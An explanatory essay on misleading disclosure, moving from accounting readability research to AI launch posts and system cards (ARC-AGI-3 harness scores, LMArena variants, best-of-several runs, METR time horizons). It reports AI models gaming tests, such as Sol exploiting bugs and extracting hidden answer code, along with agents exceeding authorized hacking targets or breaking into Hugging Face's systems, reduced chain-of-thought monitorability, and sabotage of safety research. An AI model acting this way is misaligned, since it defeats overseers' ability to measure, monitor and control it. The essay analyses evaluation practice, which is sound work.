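Li's *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (2008) found that American companies with lower earnings filed longer reports with higher Fog scores, meaning the reports were harder to read. Li used 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Earlier studies had disagreed about this link, but most of them covered fewer than 100 companies. The average report in Li's sample had about 31,000 words and a Fog score of 19.4, which is unreadable on the usual scale. Wall Street Journal editorials averaged 15.2. The detailed figures in this paragraph come from Li's 2006 draft.

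The connection with current earnings was real but tiny. Companies in the top quarter by earnings had Fog scores about 0.05 lower than those in the bottom quarter, a difference a writer could make by cutting one word from every eight sentences. Companies that made a loss scored only 0.16 higher than those that made a profit. Li wasn't surprised that the effect was small, because an annual report includes the accounts, where readers can see a loss however badly the text is written.

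Li expected hard-to-read reports to be more useful for hiding what the accounts don't show, such as whether this year's profit will last. Suppose two companies both earn an extra $100 this year. Li estimated that the one with the harder-to-read report (a fog score of 20.2 against 18.4, the gap between the top and bottom quarters) would keep about $5 less of it next year. That difference is about as large as the effect of accruals, the part of profit that a company has recorded but not yet received in cash, which accountants already treat as a warning sign. He found little evidence that companies used hard-to-read reports to hide lasting losses.

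If managers were trying to fool investors, they don't seem to have succeeded. Fog scores didn't predict how a company's shares performed over the next four years. They should have if investors had missed the warning and later learned the truth. Li says the benefit to managers "remains a puzzle", though he also says his test may have been too weak to detect a small effect.

Even if professional investors did understand unclear reports, that would give everyone else only limited protection. Small shareholders who can't follow an annual report are partly protected by the share price, which reflects the opinions of people who can. A hospital buying an AI system doesn't have this protection, because the subscription price won't fall when a few specialists notice a worrying paragraph.

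### When bad news is simply harder to explain

Bad news can take more words to explain, and longer ones, even when a company is trying to be clear. A company that has closed a division, settled a lawsuit and renegotiated its debts has more to explain than one whose sales rose while its costs didn't. Li accepts that his results can't rule out that this is why reports of bad years are harder to read. Bloomfield (2008), in *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"*, weighs several possible explanations and reads three years of one company's reports for more insight.

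Li's main reply is that the link between hard-to-read reports and short-lived profits was stronger where managers held more unexercised stock options, and so had more to gain from a high share price. That is harder to explain if bad news is hard to read only because it is complicated. He also looked for other signs of evasive writing, with mixed results. As he had predicted, profitable companies whose earnings didn't last used more words like "because" and more future-tense verbs. He had also expected, from psychologists' research on liars, that evasive managers would avoid the first person and words like "except", but neither habit was related to whether profits lasted.

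Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald argued in 2014 that the Fog index itself suits financial documents badly, because it treats words like "company", "financial" and "management" as difficult even though every investor knows them. Changing "shops" to "bakeries" in the bakery's plain sentence makes it no harder to understand, but raises its score from 8.9 to 11.4. Loughran and McDonald suggested using the size of the computer file instead. File size avoids the problem with syllables but is more open to the other objection, since a company that discloses more will usually produce a bigger file.

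Both objections have influenced later research. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research Contributions and Challenges* reports that researchers still find it hard to separate difficult language from a difficult subject. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* lists about as many papers in which managers use complexity to give more detail as papers in which they use it to hide information.

Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, try to separate complexity that conveys information from complexity that obscures it. They study the conference calls in which managers present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. The analysts have no reason to obscure the company's results, so if their questions are also complicated, the subject probably is too. Suppose analysts' questions on a call score 14 on the Fog index, and managers usually score 16 when answering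 such questions. If these managers score 19, 16 points count as information and the other three as obfuscation.

The two parts, obfuscation and informative complexity, seem to behave differently. According to Arnold's (2018) digest of *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, obfuscation was associated with a fall in liquidity of as much as 12%. Liquidity is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price, and it tends to fall when investors suspect that others know more than they do. A later paper, *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity* (Huang and Bushee, 2019), found that obfuscation on a call tended to precede weaker earnings growth, while informative complexity tended to precede stronger growth.

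This is the best reply to the objection because it starts from the premise that complexity is often innocent. It still can't identify obfuscation on a particular call, because a manager who scores three points too high may be hiding something or may just ramble when nervous.

### Words that are rosier than the numbers

Researchers measure tone by counting positive and negative words. A positive tone isn't necessarily misleading, because successful companies have more good news to report. One study of 23,400 press releases, described in Merkl-Davies and Brennan's review, found that companies that used more optimistic language tended to perform better later.

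Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, look for optimism that the figures don't justify. They estimate how positive an earnings press release would normally be, given the company's performance, risk and complexity, and call the remainder "abnormal tone". For example, if a release of 1,000 words has 30 positive words and 10 negative ones, its net score is 2%. If releases from similar companies with similar results average 0.8%, the abnormal part is 1.2 percentage points.

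Huang and colleagues found that investors reacted favourably to abnormally positive tone, but companies with more of it went on to have lower earnings and cash flows. If managers had been sharing good news that wasn't yet in the accounts, earnings should have risen. The method depends on estimating normal tone correctly, though, because a naturally excitable chief executive would score as abnormal every quarter without trying to hide anything.

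One way around this problem is to compare a company's statements with each other. *Mixed Messages*, a working paper by Tabatabaei, compares the tone of press releases with the tone of conference calls about the same results. When the two were inconsistent, share prices tended to drift down afterwards, which suggests that investors were slow to work out what the inconsistency meant. A similar comparison should be possible for AI developers, who describe the same model in a launch post and a system card.

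### An experiment with needless complexity

Company reports can be complicated for many innocent reasons, which makes the dishonest reasons hard to isolate. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) removed the innocent reasons by adapting the game in which a sender could report a secret number or stay silent. In the new version, the sender had to report the number truthfully but could make the report as complicated as they liked.

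The 294 participants played 30 rounds, with a random partner and role each time. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose a report length from 1 to 20. The computer then produced that many whole numbers, each between −10 and 10, which added up to the secret number. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess it. As in the earlier game, senders earned more for high guesses. A sender with a 2 could send "2", or could send this:

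8, −3, 5, −9, 10, −6, 2, −7, 4, 1, −10, 9, −2, 6, −8, 3, −5, 7, −4, 1

Both reports are true and contain everything the receiver needs. More than 72% of senders with a 1 or 2 sent at least 15 numbers, while more than 72% of those with a 9 or 10 sent five or fewer. If the unraveling argument held, senders would have used short reports for every number except perhaps the lowest.

Senders with a low number benefited from hiding it. When reports had between 16 and 20 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.6 and receivers guessed 4.2 on average. They overestimated a 1 by about 1.2 on average and a 2 by about 0.9. About one in six senders with a low number sent a short report anyway, so senders could have exploited receivers even more. Jin and colleagues found some signs that the senders who did this felt obliged to be clear.

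Receivers were at least partly aware of the trick. When the researchers asked participants after the game what the average secret number had been for reports that long, the average answer was 2.5, which was too low. Only 12.6% answered too high. But 33.8% overestimated their score on a test of adding up 20 numbers. Someone who adds up a long report and gets 7 ought to suspect a mistake, because senders with a 7 rarely hide it. An overconfident receiver trusts the sum and guesses 7. When the researchers modelled the guesses, naivety alone couldn't explain why receivers overestimated middling numbers, but naivety and overconfidence together could.

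This may also be why feedback helped less than it did in the silence game, since knowing that senders usually use long reports to hide low numbers doesn't improve a receiver's mental arithmetic. Receivers learned the true number after every round and got better at handling long reports, but they still overestimated low and middling numbers in the second half of the session.

The finding about overconfidence probably applies to technical reports to some extent, although reading one is very different from adding up numbers and people usually have more than a minute to do it. A buyer who finishes a long safety report and thinks he understood it may be less suspicious than one who gave up partway through.

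Experts may also choose to ignore complicated disclosures that they are able to understand. University of South Florida's *Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (2026) describes an experiment on "coordinated inattention", in which people do this because they expect others to. That can make sense for a short-term investor, whose returns depend on what others think a share is worth, but it makes less sense for a hospital, which will suffer from an unsafe product whatever other hospitals believe.

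Language models may reduce the advantage companies gain from padding their reports. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev had ChatGPT summarise company filings and conference calls. The summaries were far shorter than the originals, more strongly positive or negative in tone, and better at explaining the stock market's reaction. The researchers measured "bloat" by how much text a summary could drop, and found that companies with more bloated documents tended to have share prices that reflected information less well. However, a summary can't restore a result that the company left out, and it might repeat the company's choice of comparisons without comment.

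### Measuring these techniques in a system card

None of these studies measured system cards, and there may not yet be a published study that does. Reviewers like thezvi point out individual examples, but these can't replace a systematic count.

A researcher could calculate the Fog score of a 200-page card in seconds, but the score wouldn't mean much by itself, because a chapter on biological weapons will be full of long words however candid its writers are. It would be more useful to borrow the idea behind Bushee, Gow and Taylor's method and compare the card with an outside tester's account of the same tests, where one exists. The tester's account gives some idea of how technical the writing needs to be. If the developer's version is much harder to follow, the extra difficulty probably doesn't come from the subject.

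Order and emphasis would be easier to interpret. Someone could list every important result in the card, the page where each first appears, and whether the abstract mentions it. Suppose the card contains 20 reassuring results and 20 worrying ones, and the abstract includes eight reassuring results and one worrying one. That would be good evidence of a slanted summary if the people who sorted the results didn't know which ones were in the abstract.

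A researcher can also record which older model or competitor the developer uses as a baseline for each test, and count how often the baseline changes. They can calculate the lie factor for any graph whose underlying numbers are available. Assessing how a card assigns credit and blame would take more judgement. A card looks self-serving if it attributes good scores to the developer's safety training and bad ones to flaws in the test, but some tests really are flawed.

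The choice of figures is much harder to measure, because a system card doesn't list the results it omits, and comparing it with other cards reveals only some of them. Abnormal tone may be impossible to measure for now. Huang and colleagues could estimate how positive a press release should be because companies report earnings on a common basis. Developers have no common measure of how safe a model is, so nobody can estimate how reassuring its system card should sound.

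## Test setups, baselines and percentages in AI announcements

A misleading figure is easier to spot in a launch post than in a 200-page system card, because a launch post's claims often rest on a single number. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, it reported a score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The foundation that created the benchmark published a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same day, and both scores are correct.

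### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games. A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. The standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the "Provider Adapter", uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapter. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% on the adapter.

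OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* opens by claiming that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it leaves almost no room for a higher score. A table further down lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score came from the standard harness, but anyone reading across that row will assume that the models took the same test.

| Games | Model | Standard harness | With OpenAI's settings |
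|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private set | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Semi-private set | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Not in the launch post |
| Public set | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |

The technology news site The Next Web makes this criticism in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. This admission is rare evidence of how readers understood the comparison. On the same harness, Astra's score is eight times Sol's instead of nearly 13 times, which is still a large improvement.

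OpenAI has a good defence of the harness itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, explains that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh on each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, do neither, so the adapter is closer to what customers use. OpenAI explains this more briefly in a footnote to Astra's score. TNW agrees that the company hid nothing, since any developer can use the same features.

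None of this justifies comparing 99.9% with 7.8%. OpenAI's July post shows that the same two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, so Sol would probably have gained on the semi-private ones too. The footnote covers only Astra's score and doesn't mention that Sol was tested with a different harness. Opus 5 might have gained as well, since TNW reports that it went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. OpenAI could have tested Sol again or added a clause about the harness. There was room for one, since *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) fits both of Astra's scores into a headline.

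That row of the table is misleading, though not necessarily deliberately. Whoever compiled it may have copied Sol's score from the benchmark's public leaderboard without thinking about the harness. Even in the foundation's endorsement in the launch post, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, without mentioning that this result also came from the adapter.

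Critics can overstate their case too. TNW says OpenAI declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "on the strength of" the 99.9% score. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did tell reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but the puzzle score was probably not his only reason. According to Information Age, he singled out Astra's ability to operate a computer. ARC Prize, which thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

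### A score from a different version

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised its new Maverick model with a score from LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. But the version on LMArena wasn't the one the public could download. LMArena complained, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to appeal to voters.

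Meta had hinted at this in its announcement, which Willison also quotes, by crediting the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". Most readers would probably still have taken the score as a guide to the public model. The Decoder reports that the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

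heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta had also put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta replied that it tries many versions and had optimised this one for chat, and it denied artificially boosting its scores. But Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. His admission is some evidence of intent, but it doesn't establish who made the decision or what they expected readers to believe.

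### The best of several runs

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. The paper argued that testing several variants and publishing only the best score inflates a company's ratings.

If all the variants were equally good, only luck would separate their scores, and the earlier formula for the best of several tests would apply. To derive it, suppose every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The best of *n* runs falls below some value *x* only if every run does, and the probability of that is *x*ⁿ. The best run therefore exceeds *x* with probability 1 − *x*ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of *x* from 0 to 1 gives the expected best score:

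1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1)

If scores are random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of five runs averages 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a single run. The best of 27 averages about 0.96. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so picking the best was partly ordinary product development. A company can remove most of the luck by testing the chosen variant again and publishing the new score.

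Suppose two models are equally good, and luck makes each run equally likely to score anywhere from 54% to 60%. The first developer runs its own model five times, reports the best score, and compares it with a single run of its rival's model. On average, its best run will score 59% and the rival's single run 57%. Since each of the six runs is equally likely to score highest, the first developer will appear to be ahead five times out of six. Luck usually has a smaller effect on real benchmarks, but the leading models are often so close together that it can still change which one appears to be ahead.

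In the table in OpenAI's launch post, Astra scores 57.9% on a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%. The post doesn't give the number of runs, so a reader can't tell how much of the two-point lead might be luck. There is no evidence that OpenAI picked the best of five runs for this test.

The company discloses, in a line below its tables, that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". That can be a fair choice, because more effort usually produces better results. On ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. On the adapter, the six scores were close together and didn't rise steadily with effort. They averaged 98.3%, so choosing the highest added 1.6 points. Forlini reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches the foundation's result at maximum effort.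 The published 99.9% matches the foundation's result two settings below maximum. OpenAI may have just replaced one run with a better one, and either way the choice of run had a tiny effect compared with the harness.

Other numbers changed after OpenAI published the post. Forlini compared archived copies from launch day, and the figures in the last column come from a later version of the post.

| Result | First copy | By about 5.20 p.m. | Later version |
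|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1 on a mathematics test | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol on a test of hacking recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They also complained that Astra's system card doesn't even give the number of items in the hallucination test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by late changes but thought companies should explain them.

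The changes don't all fit the benchmaxxing explanation. Sol's higher hacking score narrowed Astra's lead, and OpenAI also raised two Anthropic scores on a health test. But a change of "a few percentage points" can matter a great deal when the number is small. The change from 4.2% to 2% cut the hallucination rate by about half, and people who read the post that evening saw the lower figure without an explanation.

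OpenAI eventually handled the hacking test better. When it restored Sol's 5.5%, it explained in a footnote that a limit on the length of each attempt had lowered Sol's score, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra's 39% is about seven times the lower figure but only about three times the higher one. A similar footnote on Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score would have addressed most of the criticism.

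### Percentages and people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It describes such conversations as "extremely rare". A reader could easily conclude that very few people are involved.

The post doesn't give the number of users. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts it at more than 800 million a week and calculates that 0.15% of 800 million, the share with signs of suicidal planning, is 1.2 million people. A further calculation gives 560,000 people, or 0.07%, with possible signs of psychosis or mania, though some people may be in both groups. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).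 If the rate hadn't changed, 1.35 million of them would have shown signs of suicidal planning.

OpenAI also reported that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Unlike the 0.15% rate, this one counts messages rather than people and includes less explicit signs. The rates are easy to confuse, and heise's *ChatGPT* treats the 0.15% as a share of conversations, arriving at 1.2 million conversations instead of 1.2 million people. The number of conversations can exceed the number of people because someone in distress may have several in a week.

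Neither number shows that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in danger. That survey figure isn't a fair baseline for the 0.15%, because it covers a whole year, one country and one age group, and includes thoughts people may never have mentioned to a chatbot.

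The 1.2 million figure is also less certain than it looks. OpenAI warns that a system for detecting something rare may flag more people wrongly than rightly. Suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users show signs of suicidal planning, and the system finds three-quarters of them, or 600,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.075% of everyone else, that adds about 600,000 more. The total is 1.2 million, but half of those people were flagged wrongly, and the system missed 200,000 users who do show signs.

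"Extremely rare" therefore describes the rate fairly but could mislead readers about how many people need help. This is a milder case than the ARC-AGI-3 comparison because OpenAI used the phrase to explain why the rate is hard to measure, and readers who knew the number of users could work out the number of people affected. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by giving that number beside the percentage.

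The post's claims of improvement are harder to interpret. OpenAI estimated that its latest changes had cut unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't give the starting rate. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20 bad answers in 100 to seven, or from 20 in 10,000 to seven. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the share of satisfactory answers rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to get them wrong, so the 9% of answers that were still unsatisfactory isn't the failure rate for ordinary users.

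The baselines also differ. The 65% and 77% figures are relative to earlier versions of GPT-5, while a separate finding that clinicians saw 52% fewer undesirable answers is relative to an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI states each comparison, but a reader who remembers only the percentages could easily think they all measure the same improvement.

Two weeks before OpenAI published the figures, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, replied in a New York Times essay that people deserve more than a company's word, and added, "Prove it", as quoted in Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*. He called for regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, according to the reprint in DT Next's *Moral hazard*. Deepfake Watch also quotes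 his objection that OpenAI had published the figures "without comparison to rates from the past few months".

OpenAI partly anticipates this objection in its post. The company compares the new model's answers with those of earlier models and warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because it is still refining its methods. The February update describes new ways of testing long conversations but gives no new figures for how many users show signs of distress.

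Adler's request is reasonable, but earlier figures for the share of users in distress would answer only part of his question. That share could fall because distressed people had stopped using ChatGPT, or rise because more of them had started to confide in it. Monthly figures for how often ChatGPT gives distressed users a bad answer would be better evidence of whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

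### Publishing all three answers

In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR was estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to report the result.

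METR (2026) published the result of each way of treating those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Someone could truthfully quote 11.3 hours to play down Sol's abilities, or 270 hours, about 24 times as high, to impress investors. METR said it would normally use the first treatment, but warned that none of the three gave a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR's tests can measure reliably. METR relied on other evidence for its conclusions about how dangerous Sol was.

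METR wasn't selling the model, so it had less reason than a developer to pick a flattering number. But it wasn't fully independent of OpenAI, whose communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR disclosed this and said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to their review. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information.

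## From test results to a safety conclusion in system cards

To conclude from an accurate test score that a model is safe, the developer also has to argue that it tested the model hard enough, that the score is on the safe side of some threshold, and that the test resembles the danger people are worried about. Someone who reads only the headline takes all three claims on trust.

### Five links in a safety claim

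Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a poison. It decides that a score of 40 on a 100-question test about laboratory mistakes would be worrying. The model answers 30 questions correctly, refuses 25 and gets 45 wrong. Every statement in the middle column of the table is true.

| Link | What the developer says | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
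| Test result | "It answered 30 of our 100 questions correctly." | It doesn't know the other 70 answers |
| Elicitation | "We asked each question once." | Asking again wouldn't help |
| Threshold | "That is below our threshold of 40." | Somebody has shown that models scoring under 40 are harmless |
| Real-world risk | "We found no sign that it gives amateurs meaningful help." | The developer watched amateurs try to use it |
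| Headline | "This is our safest model yet." | It is safe |

The refusals could reverse the conclusion. If the model could correctly answer all 25 questions it refused, it would score 55 once a user persuaded it to answer them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for Astra on 60 questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as a threshold. But it had refused many of the questions, and counting refusals as correct raised its score to 90%. The system card relies on the higher score, which is the cautious choice because Astra may not have known every answer it withheld.

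Small doubts about each step add up. If a reader is 90% sure of each of the four steps from the test result to the headline, and her doubts are unrelated, she should be only about 66% sure that all four are sound (0.9⁴). If one step fails, the test is no longer a good reason to believe the headline, though the headline may still be true, because a badly tested model can be harmless.

### Stein-Perlman's complaints in 2025

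In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that many of the test results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked strong, and that the companies rarely explained why such results indicated safety.

OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implied that they couldn't yet do so. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Its o3 model did so well on one that OpenAI called the test nearly saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI didn't say what result would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous abilities in Gemini 2.5 Pro after open-ended testing that it barely described and six multiple-choice tests, without comparing the model's scores on them with human performance.

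Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds for biological weapons but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant. It also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 is safe. On one set of hacking tests, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 did "generally" better than an older model. Stein-Perlman noted that the older model had already passed two of the three tests.

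He also argued that companies underestimated their models by testing them badly. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and its successor scored 0.24. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but a gap that large makes the small improvement between the two models hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company allowed the model several attempts.

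If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. A model with a 10% chance per attempt therefore has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Whether to count one attempt or ten depends on the danger. The ten-attempt figure suits a search for security flaws, where someone can try repeatedly and keep whatever works, better than it suits mixing chemicals, where the first failure may be fatal.

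Stein-Perlman admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples of bad elicitation, because the companies published too little for a systematic comparison. His examples therefore show that such failures happened, but not how common they were.

### Which complaints still apply

OpenAI has answered several of these complaints in the Astra card. It gives a numerical threshold for each biology test and compares Astra with human experts on those about laboratory work. Astra passed three of the four thresholds for OpenAI's High level, so the company treats it as able to give novices meaningful help. Critics can no longer object that OpenAI explains away the results.

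OpenAI still has to justify its claim that Astra falls short of the next level, Critical, at which a model could help an expert design a dangerous new pathogen. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, one of which asks the model to predict how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals. OpenAI set three of these thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and admits choosing them was difficult. It also says the coronavirus test is less directly relevant to a threat than the design problem it stands in for. Readers can now see how OpenAI reached its conclusion, but inferring real-world risk from the test results is still largely a matter of judgement.

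The earlier complaint about thresholds applies almost unchanged to AI self-improvement. Astra fixed 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. OpenAI says this is below its threshold for High capability, but doesn't state the threshold in the text. It also says that Astra "performs strongly" on another self-improvement test, a phrase about as vague as Anthropic's "generally". Anthropic did explain its reasoning on a similar question in its Opus 4.6 card, though it relied partly on a staff survey.

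OpenAI's treatment of elicitation has improved too. It reports that Astra solved 99% of the problems in a reverse-engineering test when given four attempts at each, and the launch post gives the single-attempt figure of 88%. For some dangerous biology tasks, OpenAI used a version of the model without the usual refusals. It also warns that its results are a lower bound on what Astra can do, so both high and low scores are more concerning than they would be if taken at face value.

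### Worse results under a reassuring headline

A system card can include every important result and still give the wrong impression of them. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, made this criticism of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CAISS compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

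Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points to three results that got worse. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. It was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it read and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all three results, but Simula says it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline" and calls this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows.

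The criticism seems partly right. Simula's summary doesn't give the rates behind "seven times more likely", a figure that sounds dramatic without them. On hidden instructions, Anthropic says Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark and was broadly comparable with its predecessors overall, so whether it does worse than they did may depend on the test. In its own summary of the card, Anthropic also disclosed that some results had got worse, saying that Mythos 5 is slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview and sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions.

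Simula also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, and that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material in its training data. But it says Anthropic still disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about such contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'. It found similar safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Readers who heard only the criticisms of Anthropic might wrongly conclude that its rivals' cards were better.

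### GPT-6 Astra: better aligned and harder to monitor

OpenAI's launch post for Astra begins by calling it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". An aligned model is, roughly, one that acts as its makers and users intend. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, was harder to monitor for signs of misbehavior than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

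OpenAI disclosed both findings on 3 September 2026, but gave them different prominence in different documents.

| Document | Better alignment | Harder to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post | First sentence | Sixth headed section, after the improvements in alignment |
| Safety overview | Third of seven points | Fifth of seven points |
| System card | Third of seven opening points | Fifth of seven opening points |

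OpenAI's short *Safety overview* (2026) states plainly in its fifth point that monitorability has decreased. Someone who opened either of the safety documents would probably have seen this. In the launch post, a table of alignment results appears near the end, after sections on computer use, office work, coding, science and cybersecurity, and none of its six rows measures monitorability.

The same table gives little support for the claim about "the world's" most aligned model. OpenAI gives competitors' scores in only one row, for a test of how often a model does something harmful while operating a computer. Astra did so in 2.4% of cases and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in 9.5%. That is a good result for Astra, but OpenAI designed the test and gives no score for Google's model.

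#### From 18.8% to 3.4%

The system card describes a similar test in simulated workplaces. Sol produced a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a leak of private data, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra did so in 3.4%. Those figures are for the models without OpenAI's confirmation policy, which users get by default and which tells a model when to stop and ask for their approval.

| Setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol's rate divided by Astra's |
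|---|---|---|---|
| System card, without confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| System card, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |
| Launch post, without extra protections | 22.0% | 2.4% | 9.2 |
| Launch post, with a second model reviewing risky actions | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.4 |

Testing without safeguards makes sense as a way to find out how the model itself tends to behave, but a customer switching from Sol to Astra would get the smaller improvement. OpenAI published both sets of figures, so readers are misled when somebody repeats only the larger improvement. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports the fall from 18.8% to 3.4% without mentioning the policy, though it immediately adds the finding that Astra is harder to monitor.

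OpenAI deliberately filled these tests with ambiguous instructions and other traps, so none of the percentages is a failure rate for ordinary use.

#### What 0% means

In the launch post's introduction, OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of attempts at very difficult hacking problems, while Astra did so in 0%. OpenAI had planted a tempting, unauthorized target near each problem and counted how often each model attacked it. OpenAI built the test after a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

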